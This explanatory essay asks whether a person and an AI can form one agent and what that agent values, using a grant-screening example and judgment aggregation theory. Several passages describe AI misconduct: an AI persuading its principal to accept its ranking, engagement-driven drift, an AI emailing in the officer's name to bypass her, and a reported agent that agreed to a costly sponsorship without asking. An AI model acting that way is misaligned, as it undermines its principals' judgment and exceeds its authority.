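# Whether a person and an AI can form one agent, and how to tell what that agent values

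## What it would mean for a person and an AI to be one agent

A person who works with an AI system may be using a tool, cooperating with another agent, or forming part of a larger agent that includes them both. Here, an agent is a system that has goals, represents its surroundings, and acts on those representations to reach its goals. It need not be alive or conscious. Philip Pettit, a philosopher who writes on groups as agents, gives the example of a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. The robot has to detect a bottle's size and position and adjust its movements until the bottle stands. People are agents by this definition, and some AI systems plausibly are. Many philosophers would add companies and states. Whether one person and one AI system can together form an agent is a newer question, and it raises the question of what that agent would value.

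Suppose a grant officer and an AI system together screen forty applications for a charity's one grant. The AI system ranks all forty by expected benefit per pound and passes the top ten to the officer. She strikes out any applicant she doubts can deliver, and the highest-ranked application that remains gets the money. Alone, the officer would fund a youth theatre, but it ranks fourteenth, so the AI system doesn't pass it to her. The AI system ranks a tutoring programme first, but the officer strikes it out because she remembers the applicant abandoning a project two years earlier. The grant goes to a village bus service, which neither of them would have chosen alone.

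The officer signed the form, so she answers to the charity's board for the decision. Her signature doesn't settle much about who made it, because she never weighed the bus service against the theatre, and the AI system had no record of the abandoned project. The odd outcome doesn't prove that the two formed one agent, since two friends who want different restaurants often end up in a third without forming a new agent. To tell which description of the pair is right, one has to ask what would happen if either member left or changed its mind.

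### Three descriptions of the same grant

On the first description, the goal belongs to the officer and the AI system is her tool. *Cognition spaces* (2026), which maps human-AI pairings by features such as the complexity of the artificial part and the amount of exchange between the two, puts simple systems in this class, where the person selects from the limited range of things the machine can do. If the tool description is right and the charity replaces the AI system with one that ranks differently, the officer will notice grants moving away from what she wants. She will then change the criteria or ask for a longer shortlist until the choices match her goal again. If the charity replaces the officer instead, the goal will change. A successor who cares about sport will soon be using the same software to find sports clubs. And if the officer changes her mind, the grants will change as soon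 as she rewrites the instructions. The youth theatre is harder to fit to this description, but it doesn't rule it out, since she may have set up the ranking precisely because she distrusts her own fondness for theatre.

Whether a person and an AI form one agent doesn't depend on how much of the work each does. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations on a five-step scale, from tasks that the AI handles alone to tasks that need a person's continuous involvement. An officer who hands all the screening to a system that faithfully pursues her aims is at the AI-alone end of that scale, but the system is still her tool. It also doesn't matter much who directs whom. In the arrangement that *Human Tool* (2026) examined, an AI agent planned the work and asked people for preferences and subjective judgement, and these people got better results with less effort. The AI ran the job,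 but success still depended on whether the people found the result useful and felt it was theirs.

In the second description, two agents share an action, which means they intentionally do something together without forming a third agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to rain, people scattered across a park run to a shelter. In another case, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributes the difference to what each of them intends, so no additional agent is needed to hold the intention. If the officer and the AI system cooperate in this sense, a change of mind in one calls for a response from the other. For example, if the officer decides that half the money must go to rural projects, the AI system proposes a new split or objects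 to the cost. The two then agree on new terms, or one of them withdraws and the joint work stops. Nothing in this arrangement tends to return the grants to their old pattern, and a new member also requires new terms.

Researchers disagree about whether today's systems can do their part in such an arrangement. *Acting with AI* (2026), which is about legal liability, denies that they can and treats the user's sense of a shared plan as an illusion that the system's behaviour creates. Richter and Schwabe (2025) argue that an AI can count as a team member even though it lacks human-like shared understanding. The two-agent description also has an unequal version, in which one agent acts for the other. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines delegated agency as acting for a principal under limited authority that the principal can revoke, and calls it "symbiotic" when the delegate stays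 continuously coupled to the principal. There are still two agents however close the coupling is, because one holds a mandate from the other, and if the officer revokes that mandate, the AI system's part in the screening ends.

On the third description, the pair is a composite agent, an agent whose parts are, or could be, agents themselves. A group agent is a composite agent organised so that the group has beliefs and goals of its own, as a company may. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List counts firms, courts and states as group agents, but not workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. He holds that in those cases only the individuals are agents, even if they share an intention. Disagreement among members does not disqualify a group, so the officer's fondness for the theatre does not rule out treating the pair as an agent.

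If the third description is right, the goal belongs to the arrangement, which consists of the ranking criteria, the officer's power to strike out applicants, and the record of past grants. The goal should then outlast either member. A new officer in the same role would fund much the same sort of project, and an officer's private change of heart about theatre would make no difference, because that preference never affected the decisions. A fixed procedure would behave this way too, but it isn't an agent, because it doesn't correct for errors. Suppose an update makes the AI system favour glossy applications. A fixed procedure would let them through, but a composite agent would notice that the grants were going wrong and compensate. The officer might strike out more applicants and the AI system might reweight its criteria in response, so that the money still went where it went before.

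This test is rough when there are only two members. Replacing one employee in a thousand hardly changes a company, but replacing one member of a pair changes half of it. A goal that survives the swap is therefore strong evidence for a composite agent, while a goal that doesn't survive is weaker evidence against one. List mentions hybrid systems, such as drones with remote human pilots, but sets them aside. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that a human-machine system can be a genuine collective agent if its parts have aligned goals, complement each other's functions and interact in a stable way.

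### Predicting the pair as if it were one agent

Unlike a company, which has a charter that an observer can look up, a pair made up of a person and an AI often offers little evidence beyond its behaviour. A standard way of reading behaviour for signs of agency is the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the steps in *True Believers*. The observer decides to treat the system as rational, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs. Someone playing chess against a computer does this without thinking when they predict that it won't take a knight because it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett contrasts the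 intentional stance with the physical stance, which means predicting from a thing's material and the laws of physics, and with the design stance, which means assuming that a thing will work as its maker intended. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring.

We can predict the grant decision by taking the intentional stance toward the pair. If we treat the pair as one agent that believes the ranking and what the officer remembers, and that wants the most benefit from applicants who will finish the job, we would expect it to choose the bus service. That prediction is correct, and it doesn't depend on the theatre.

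Such predictions are easy to make. Dennett applies the stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. One successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that the officer and the AI system form one agent. The one-agent description has to predict something that a description of the officer, the AI system and their rules would miss, or make the same predictions with much less effort. Jan Kulveit, who studies agents that contain other agents, makes a similar comparison when he looks for systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. One of his readers objected that a single human mind can also be modelled as many agents and that doing so achieves little. The same objection might also apply to modelling the officer and the AI system as one agent.

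Dennett and List disagree about what predictive success would establish. Dennett holds that any system the strategy predicts reliably and in many situations is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is no further fact to find. List regards predictive success only as good evidence of agency. He holds that being an agent means actually having states that represent the world and states that motivate, and acting on them (conditions he takes from his work with Pettit). On List's view, a person and an AI could therefore be predictable as one agent without being one.

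A yes or no answer may also be too crude. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break agency down into seven capacities, including representing the environment, planning, learning and autonomy, which a system can have to different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has some of these capacities to a small degree. The officer and the AI system might score well on representation, since together they know more about the applicants than either does alone, but poorly on autonomy if the charity's board sets all their aims.

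### Whether it is an agent, and what it values

Even if the pair counts as an agent, what it values is still an open question. Values are the relatively stable standards by which an agent ranks outcomes, and they differ from its goal in a particular task. The officer's goal one morning may be to clear ten applications before lunch. If she prefers projects that reach isolated people in one grant round after another, that preference is a value. Values can still change, since *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that behaviour also shapes them.

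Formal work usually represents what an agent wants by a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score such that the agent prefers outcomes with higher expected scores. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world but score it in opposite ways, because one wants as many as possible and the other wants as few as possible.

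A group's values are not necessarily the sum of its members' values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Cold War graduate student doing rocket research on a government grant, who might have been part of a country set on winning the space race while thinking only about the mortgage. According to List, formal results on group judgement show that a group's attitude on an issue need not be a simple function of its members' attitudes on that issue, and in extreme cases no member shares it. Jørgensen and colleagues find something similar in the actor-critic system, a common machine-learning design. The actor picks whatever action the critic rates highly, and the critic adjusts its ratings only to make them more accurate. Neither component is maximising the real reward, but the system as a whole acts as though it were.

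Knowing that something is an agent also doesn't tell us what it values. As Jørgensen and colleagues note, a utility function that gives every outcome the same score fits any behaviour, because no other choice would have scored higher. It rules nothing out, so it can't help us predict what the agent will do. The grant case raises a less extreme version of this problem. The award to the bus service fits equally well with an agent that values benefit from reliable applicants, one that favours the countryside, or one that mainly wants to avoid the embarrassment of a failed project. All three are agents, but their next grants could be quite different.

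### Aligned with the officer, or with the pair

Whether the AI system is a tool or part of a composite agent matters when someone asks if it is aligned, which roughly means that it acts in line with somebody's values. If it is a tool, those values are most obviously the officer's, but if the two form a composite agent, they could also be the pair's. If every grant in a year went to the project that the pair's joint standards favoured, but the officer would privately have preferred a different one each time, the AI system would have served the pair very well. Whether it had served the officer would depend on whether she endorsed those standards or had merely got used to them.

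The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, based at Charles University in Prague, describes the same difficulty inside a single person. In its toy model, the principal has several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and a rule, such as voting, for combining the parts' preferences into one. "Alignment with the principal" then has several meanings, some of them incompatible, and proposals for aligning AI are often based on one of them without stating which. The group warns that, under some of these meanings, an AI that looked successfully aligned would have a reason to make the principal's parts agree with each other. In the grant case, the AI system could similarly remove its friction with the officer by persuading the officer to accept its ranking.

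That could happen without anyone intending it. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in joint work, describes people who gradually adopt a machine's criteria and lose some of their ability to judge its advice. An officer affected in this way would report that she and the AI system agreed about nearly everything, and a check that relied on her approval would find nothing wrong. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes how a system's output drifts away from what the user asks for in the current message, and attributes this to a loop between the system's efforts to keep the user in the conversation and the user's corrections. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure how often it operates.

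Tying the AI system tightly to the officer's present values may not solve this problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulated populations of user-AI pairs whose values change together as the world shifts. In the simulation, a fixed strength of alignment could slow people's adaptation and lock them into values that no longer suited their circumstances. The model is deliberately simple and includes no real users, so it shows how this could happen but not how likely it is. Still, anyone who calls the system "aligned with the officer" needs to specify whether they mean her values when she started or her values after a year of working with the ranking.

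### Where the question came from

The question draws on fields that developed largely separately. Philosophers of group agency have long asked whether a company's goals are anything more than those of its managers and shareholders. Others, notably Searle and Michael Bratman in the early 1990s, wanted to explain how people act together without positing group minds. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The extended mind* (1998) that things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking, and *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) applies that argument to AI systems. In July 2025 the Institute for Ethics in AI held a conference in Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, that brought together research on organised groups and on AI.

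The mathematical work is more recent. Game theory handles relations between agents on the same level, such as rivals or trading partners. The Prague group argues that no comparably good theory exists for the relation between an agent and the agents inside it, which influence each other. For example, a company depends on its staff and also tries to make them more loyal. Jørgensen and colleagues address part of this gap by studying when a model with a single agent can stand in for a model with several. They say that earlier causal and decision-theoretic definitions of agency covered only individual agents.

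## The functional test: beliefs, goals and consistency in the pair

List takes his conditions for agency from *Group Agency* (2011), his book with Pettit. The conditions are functional, meaning they concern what a system does and leave open what it is made of. An agent must have representational states, which depict how things are; motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be; and the capacity to process the two together, so that it intervenes when they don't match.

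The officer obviously meets these conditions, but it is less obvious whether the AI system does. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, checks large language models against the same conditions. Such a model's representational states would include its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the temporary values it computes from the text it is processing. Its motivational states would include the user's prompt and any fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes how it responds. It acts by generating text. Dai accepts that a system like this may well be an agent by List and Pettit's conditions, but considers those conditions a poor guide to ethics. On a competing view, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent makes decisions based on its own desires, and AI systems do not qualify.

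If the prompt counts as part of the AI system's motivation, some of that motivation comes directly from the officer. When she tells the system to rank by expected benefit per pound, she states her own goal and gives it to the system. The two then pursue the same goal, but we would expect the same of a person using a tool, so this is not evidence that they form a third agent.

### Applying the conditions to the pair

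Something that only one member knows can still be part of what the pair represents if it affects what the pair does. The AI system has no record of the abandoned project, but the officer remembers it, and the tutoring programme doesn't get the grant as a result. If she also knows that the programme's director keeps bees, and nothing the pair does depends on it, that belief is hers alone. The scores of the thirty applications she never sees are also part of what the pair represents, because they determine which applications reach her.

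The pair's motivation is harder to locate. The ranking criteria favour benefit per pound, and the officer's strikes favour applicants who finish what they start. Together they select for the most benefit from reliable applicants, though nobody wrote that down as the aim. A motivational state can be unwritten, but it has to affect what the pair does when results fall short of the aim, and many pairs would fail that requirement.

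Suppose the village bus stops running in its third month. An agent that wanted isolated villages to have transport would respond, for example by withholding the next payment or looking for another operator. If the AI system's part ended with the ranking and the officer's with her signature, neither responds. The pair made one choice and isn't pursuing anything. The pair seems to come much closer to meeting the third condition if the AI system receives the applicant's monthly reports and flags a missing one, and the officer then calls to find out why.

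List and Pettit also expect an agent's attitudes to be coherent. Their earlier paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), defines this for judgments, meaning plain acceptance or rejection with no degrees of confidence. A set of judgments is complete if it includes either a yes or a no to every proposition at issue. It is consistent if it never includes both a proposition and its negation. It is deductively closed if it includes everything at issue that follows from it.

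These demands extend over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its decision must fit the two earlier judgments unless it revises one of them. The grant pair could face the same problem. In January the officer resolves that every second grant will go to a rural project. In April, after a run of failures, the AI system starts excluding applicants without audited accounts. In September a rural grant is due and no rural applicant has audited accounts. The pair now has to give up one of the policies, even though each made sense when the pair adopted it.

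### Three voters and a contradiction

A group could try to form its views by majority vote on each question. For a single choice between two options, a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952 strongly supports this method. The theorem, which List and Pettit recall in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, shows that majority voting is the only procedure that meets a short list of minimal conditions, including that every combination of votes has an outcome and that all votes have equal weight.

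Problems arise when the questions are connected. In an example that List and Pettit take from legal scholars, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
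| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but separate majorities find that there was a valid contract, that it was breached, and that the defendant is not liable. The court can decide liability from the votes on the two premises, in which case the defendant loses, or from the votes on liability alone, in which case the defendant wins. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its majority on every question can't be sure that its views will be rational together.

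In a more extreme example of theirs, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If the company follows the majority votes on the premises, it gives up the pay rise against the wishes of everyone in it.

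List and Pettit proved that other procedures run into the same problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members judging at least two separate propositions, the conjunction of the two, and the negation of that conjunction. It has three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments by the members.
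- Anonymity: if the members swapped their sets of judgments with each other, the group's judgments would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets all three always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

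The court example proves this for three members. Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of supporters matters. Three claims have exactly two supporters each: that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable. The procedure must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the court contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires the court to hold that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

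### Two voters and a gap

Majority voting in a pair requires unanimity, because there is no third member to break a tie. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) defines majority voting as accepting a proposition when more members accept it than don't, so with two members, both must accept it.

Unanimity can't produce the court's contradiction, because the pair accepts only what the officer also accepts, and any selection from her consistent judgments is consistent. The pair's judgments are also deductively closed, because anything that follows from the members' shared beliefs follows from what each of them believes, so each already accepts it. But the pair's judgments are incomplete, because it has no view on anything its members disagree about. The theorem also applies here, and its proof for two members is very short. If the officer accepts a claim and the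 AI system rejects it, the claim and its negation have one supporter each, so a procedure that counts supporters must accept both or neither.

These gaps are inconvenient because the officer and the AI system are most likely to disagree about applicants on whom they have different information, and those are the applicants for whom a second opinion is worth having. If the pair holds only the views that both members share, it has no view on the tutoring programme's reliability.

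A pair can fill the gaps by treating disagreement as a no. Suppose it accepts "this project is needed" if both members do, and otherwise accepts that the project isn't needed. If it handles "this project is feasible" and "this project is both needed and feasible" in the same way, its answers will be complete and consistent whatever the members think. The procedure avoids the theorem by breaking systematicity, since a yes needs both members and a no needs only one. The drawback is that the result now depends heavily on how the question is worded. A disagreement counts against the applicant if the form asks "Is this project feasible?" but in the applicant's favour if it asks "Is this project too risky?"

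Anonymity is also an odd requirement for a person and an AI who know different things, and later results do without it. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) discusses requirements modelled on those in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about preferences, including that the group preserves unanimous judgments and that no single member dictates its views. Whether a procedure can meet these requirements depends on how the propositions are connected.

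### Dividing the questions between the members

The officer and the AI system could each decide the questions they are better placed to answer, instead of voting on everything. Suppose the charity funds a project if it is needed and feasible. The officer decides whether it is needed, because she knows the villages, and the AI system decides whether it is feasible, because it has the delivery records of hundreds of earlier projects. An application arrives for a mobile library. The officer thinks the villages need one but the applicant will never find drivers. The AI system rates the project as feasible but not needed, because many residents already borrow books online.

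| | Needed? | Feasible? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | yes | no | no |
| AI system | no | yes | no |
| Pair | yes, as the officer decides | yes, as the AI system decides | yes |

The pair funds the library, though each member alone would have turned it down, and that was the only judgment they agreed on. The pair's answer on funding follows from its answers on need and feasibility, so unlike the court's majority, it doesn't contradict itself.

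Dietrich and List describe a committee in the same position. Half its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The committee lets each half decide its own question. Both answers are yes, which implies that there will be warming, yet every member rejects that conclusion.

Dietrich and List consider procedures that accept every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments, give at least two members the right to decide at least one question each, and adopt whatever the members unanimously accept. They prove that no such procedure always yields consistent group judgments if the questions are connected. Roughly, two questions are connected if an answer to one and an answer to the other are each consistent with other things the group might accept, but the two answers together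 are not. "Needed" and "feasible" are connected because the pair can't accept both and also refuse the money. If the AI system only decided whether the form had a signature, and nothing else depended on that, there would be no conflict. The result generalises Amartya Sen's "liberal paradox" of 1970, in which individual rights conflict with respect for unanimous preferences.

Giving the members weaker rights doesn't help much, because the result still holds if each member can only veto either answer to its own question, as long as the group must answer every question. If the officer can block both "needed" and "not needed", and the pair has to say one or the other, it will end up saying what she thinks. Deference is more promising. Dietrich and List note that the conflict can disappear when individual judgments meet special conditions. In the library case, it would be enough for each member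 to accept the other's answer to the question assigned to the other. The officer would then accept that the project was feasible, the AI system would accept that it was needed, and both would favour funding it. The pair would still fund the library, but its members would now agree with that decision.

### Does the pair have a view of its own?

The mobile library looks like the pair's own decision, since neither member made it and both opposed it. In passages from *Group Agency* that Spiegel (2026) quotes in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, List and Pettit conclude from the impossibility results that a rational group has to develop "a mind of its own". They point out that when a group derives its conclusion from its judgments on the premises, its members' views on that conclusion are neither sufficient nor necessary to determine the group's view.

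A spreadsheet could produce the same decision, however. One cell would hold the officer's answer about need, another the AI system's answer about feasibility, and a third would display "fund" when both were yes. The result would differ from what both members wanted, but nobody would conclude that the spreadsheet had a view about libraries. So an output that differs from what the members wanted isn't enough for the pair to have a view.

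A view also affects decisions after the one that produced it. Suppose the pair accepted in March that the library's organiser can find drivers, and in September the organiser returns to ask for money to run a second van. If the pair relies on its earlier judgment, or gives a reason for dropping it, that judgment is functioning as a belief. If the officer and the AI system fill in the two cells again without regard to the earlier answer, the pair has only produced two separate outputs.

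The officer can also get round the procedure. If she is sure that the library will fail, she can lie and say it isn't needed, and the money will go elsewhere. Her belief about the drivers and her wish to stop the grant explain that outcome, and attributing a view to the pair adds nothing to the explanation. Someone who had predicted the pair's decision from its members' honest opinions would have been wrong. Pairs are especially vulnerable to this kind of manipulation because each member controls a whole premise.

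### Noticing contradictions and repairing them

Pettit's further test is how a group handles its own inconsistencies. A collection of people can be consistent by luck, or because their questions never overlap, but a group agent has to notice when its judgments conflict and respond. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe one way to do this, in which the members vote on each question as it comes up and compare the result with everything the group has already accepted. If there is a conflict, they treat the result as a straw vote, review the judgments that can't all stand, and decide which one to give up.

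With two members, that last step can easily end in deadlock. In the September case, the officer might want to keep the promise to rural applicants while the AI system, based on its analysis, favoured keeping the rule about audited accounts. A pair therefore needs a rule for deciding what to revise when its members disagree. The rule might give priority to the policy with better evidence, or let the officer choose as long as she records a reason that the pair must follow in later cases.

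Pettit has since separated group agency into five elements: flexibility of purpose, the acquiescence of the individuals, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. The two about voice are the most relevant to the officer and the AI system. Someone has to be able to speak for the group, and the discursive dilemma makes it hard to work out what that person will say, because the members' opinions may not combine into a position anyone could defend.

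Carol Rovane sets a stricter test in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998). For her, a single agent must be committed to overall rational unity, which means trying to resolve its contradictions, work out what its beliefs imply, rank its preferences, and act on what it judges best all things considered. In her view, several people can form one agent if they have a project that requires them to deliberate from a single point of view, and one human being can contain several agents. The unity only has to cover the project, so the officer's weekend at the theatre wouldn't count against it.

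By this standard, the pair that funded the library does badly, even if its records are perfect. The officer had a reason to doubt that the applicant would find drivers, and the AI system had evidence that demand was low. Neither consideration affected the outcome, because each of them answered only one question. A rationally unified pair would have compared the officer's doubts with the delivery records before deciding on feasibility, and the online borrowing figures with what she knew about the villages. It might still have funded the library, but only after considering everything its members knew.

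Common ways of working with an AI system would fare quite differently on these tests. Suppose the officer opens a new conversation for each application and the AI system keeps nothing from earlier ones. Only she can detect that today's answer contradicts last month's, so any consistency in the grants comes from her, and describing the AI system as a tool fits well. If the AI system saves every decision with its reasons and warns her about conflicts, the pair can notice them. But if she is free to ignore the warnings, the pair still can't reliably repair them.

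To pass Pettit's test, the pair would need a saved record that both members consult, a rule for revising it, and someone who answers for the result. Here is how that might work when the second van comes up. The AI system finds the earlier judgment that the applicant could find drivers, along with a new report that the library missed half its stops for want of one. It puts both in front of the officer. Under the revision rule, the new evidence prevails, so the pair withdraws the earlier judgment and reviews two other grants that relied on the same applicant. When the board asks why the charity has changed its mind, the officer explains the pair's reasons from the record. She doesn't say that she had expected this all along, although she had, because she is speaking for the pair. (Whether the pair could deserve blame for the wasted money is a separate matter.)

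This arrangement also fits the idea that a composite agent's goal should outlast its members, because a new officer or a replacement AI system would inherit the record and the rule. A database alone wouldn't pass the test. Many databases automatically reject a new entry that contradicts an existing one, but they don't work out which of the two is wrong.

Pettit holds that a group agent comes into existence when individuals undertake to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, objects that this looks like a step only an existing agent could take. The grant case can avoid this problem because the charity's board can design the record and the rule before the officer and the AI system start work. But the commitment to consistency is then the board's, at least at first. If the officer maintains the record only because her contract requires it,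 the pair could carry out every step of the repair without either member having committed the pair to anything.

### Is the pair only a fiction?

Some philosophers think that group agents don't exist, however well organised the group. In *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016), Kirk Ludwig argues that "They carried the table" means that there was a carrying of the table in which each of them, and nobody else, was an agent. "They" refers to several people, and the sentence can be true without any further agent. Ludwig later extended this approach to institutions, where people accept that someone in a certain role can act on behalf of others. On this kind of analysis, "the pair funded the library" means that the officer and the AI system each said yes, and the charity had agreed to treat two yeses as an award.

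Spiegel reaches a similar conclusion from anthropology, starting with Michael Tomasello's account of how early humans came to hunt together, in which each hunter has a role and all of them know that they share a goal. Spiegel argues that such people synchronise their intentions, and that an aggregation rule can describe the result without adding anything to the individuals. List and Pettit argue against eliminating groups on the grounds that treating a group as an agent is often the simpler explanation. Spiegel considers this merely practical, since the laws of thermodynamics are also simpler than a description of every particle and still reduce to statistical mechanics. Spiegel also thinks one can respond to the impossibility theorems without a group mind, because when a procedure fails to produce a consistent result, one can relax its conditions, or the members can simply go along with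 some result.

The comparison with thermodynamics is less damaging than it looks. Physicists can explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its particles without concluding that gases have no temperature. Reducing the pair to its members could likewise explain how the pair has beliefs without showing that it has none. Spiegel's point about relaxing the conditions is stronger. The theorems show that certain procedures can't always produce a rational set of group views, but showing that an agent with such views exists takes a further argument.

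Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three ways of calling group agents fictions. The first is to say that talk of group agency is a metaphor. The second is to say that the agency really belongs to a distinct individual or set of individuals. The third is to say that a theory of the social world can do without group agents.

A pair with the record and the revision rule could answer fairly well the charge that calling it an agent is only a metaphor. Its judgment about the drivers functioned as a belief because it guided later grants until evidence overturned it. It is harder to deny that the agency belongs to individuals rather than to the pair itself. It can't belong to either the officer or the AI system alone, because both opposed the library, but Ludwig could reply that it belongs to the two of them together under a rule the board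 chose.

The pair's small size counts against it most on the question of whether it is dispensable in theory. List and Pettit compare groups with brains. Predicting what a person will do from individual neurons is so difficult that we have to speak of beliefs and desires, and they think predicting a large group from its members is similarly difficult. Predicting the pair from two members and one rule isn't difficult, at least at the start, since the whole library case fits in a three-row table. But after two hundred grants and thirty revisions, someone who knew exactly what the officer and the AI system thought that morning, but hadn't seen the record, would often get the pair's decision wrong. Ludwig or Spiegel could add the record to the description of the individuals and predict correctly again. They would then disagree with Pettit about whether the record is part of the agent or only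 something the officer and the AI system consult.

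## The shared-intention test: whether an AI can join in a plan

Someone who agrees with Ludwig that the pair is nothing more than its members can still say that the officer and the AI system do things together. But that claim could be false. If the officer adds up a budget on a calculator, she and the calculator haven't added it up together, and a more capable machine might also be only a tool.

Suppose that, before paying the village bus service its first instalment, the charity wants to know whether the operator can keep a bus running for a year. The officer and the AI system spend three days finding out. The AI system checks the accounts and insurance documents, while the officer phones the parish councils and the operator's previous funder. Whether they are doing this together depends on what acting together requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

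### Four accounts of acting together

John Searle holds that each participant has a we-intention, a state of one person's mind whose content is that *we* are doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats this state as primitive, meaning that it can't be reduced to ordinary intentions to do one's own part. He supports this with the example of a class of business school graduates who have read Adam Smith. Each intends to pursue his own interests, believes that this is his part in helping humanity, and expects the others to do the same. They all intend to do their parts, but they don't help humanity together, because they aren't cooperating.

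In Searle's view, a we-intention doesn't require a real partner. I can intend that we push a stalled car even if the person beside me is only stretching his calves against it, or if I am hallucinating him. The officer could likewise sincerely intend that she and the AI system check the operator, whatever is going on inside the system. This may explain why such work feels shared, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether the work is shared. Searle's picnickers and dancers make the same movements, so behavior alone doesn't distinguish them. He also treats a we-intention as a primitive state, so it has no components to look for in a machine.

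In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) explains shared intention using the ordinary intentions of people who plan, without adding a special kind of intention. Someone who intends to do something, rather than merely wanting to, has to settle on means, keep the plan consistent with their other plans and beliefs, and not reopen the matter without a reason. On his account, a shared intention is a set of such intentions, held by different people, that refer to each other in the right way. He imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue beside a stranger. All three keep pace without colliding, and each does what is best for them given what the others are doing. The friends are walking together, but neither is walking together with the stranger, so smooth coordination isn't enough to make an activity shared.

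Margaret Gilbert, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, holds that people share an intention when and only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a joint commitment starts when everyone openly expresses readiness for it and ends only when everyone agrees to end it. While it lasts, each participant owes it to the others to do their part. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack races ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him.

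Raimo Tuomela's later work is about the mode in which people think. In accounts of this type, according to Shussett's *Group Agency*, people stop thinking in the "I-mode" and form intentions as members of a group, then work out their own intentions from those. Tuomela also requires all the participants to share the group's reasons. That is a strong demand, since politicians from rival parties can pass a law together while each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. The charity could write its reason for the check into the AI system's instructions, but Tuomela's condition would also require both the AI system and the officer to act for that reason, and the officer may only want to avoid trouble with the board.

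### Checking the bus operator by Bratman's conditions

Bratman's account is the easiest to apply to a machine because it describes what each attitude does. He offers seven conditions as sufficient for sharing an intention and acting on it. He leaves open that people could share an intention in some other way, so a pair that fails one of the conditions might still share an intention.

Each participant must intend the joint activity, so the AI system has to intend that the two of them check the operator, not only that it finish reading the accounts. A language model on its own would have trouble keeping such an intention for three days, because it retains nothing from one query to the next unless someone supplies the earlier material again (*Agent Identity Evals*, 2025). Developers work around this by storing plans outside the model. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes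 a memory that records each pending intention with its objective, an optional condition for acting on it, whether it recurs, and the evidence behind it. Building plans into software is an older idea than language models. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, describes the belief-desire-intention model, long used to design software agents, as a computational version of Bratman's theory of individual planning.

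A stored plan works like an intention only if it affects what else the AI system is willing to do. For Bratman, an intention filters out options that would prevent its success. If a colleague asks the AI system on the second day to send the operator the payment letter, the plan should make it object that the check isn't finished. If it sends the letter while the plan is still in its memory, the plan isn't working like an intention.

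The intentions must also interlock, meaning that each participant intends the activity to succeed partly through the other's intention. Bratman contrasts this with a "mafia" case, in which two people each intend that they go for a walk, but each plans to force the other to come. Suppose the officer is slow to telephone the councils, so the AI system emails them in her name and marks her part as done. The check is complete, but the AI system has bypassed her. To interlock with her intention, its plan would need to include steps that only her own decision can complete.

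Each must also intend their detailed plans to mesh. If one person plans to drive to New York and the other means to trick them onto a train, they don't share an intention to go there. In the grant case, the officer may plan to question the previous funder in confidence while the AI system plans to send the operator a list of the funder's complaints. If the AI system intends their plans to mesh, it will look for clashes like this and raise them before it acts. *Acting with AI* recounts a failure of this kind, reported by the *New York Times*. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He had authorised the outreach, but while he slept the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs without ever asking him about paying for one.

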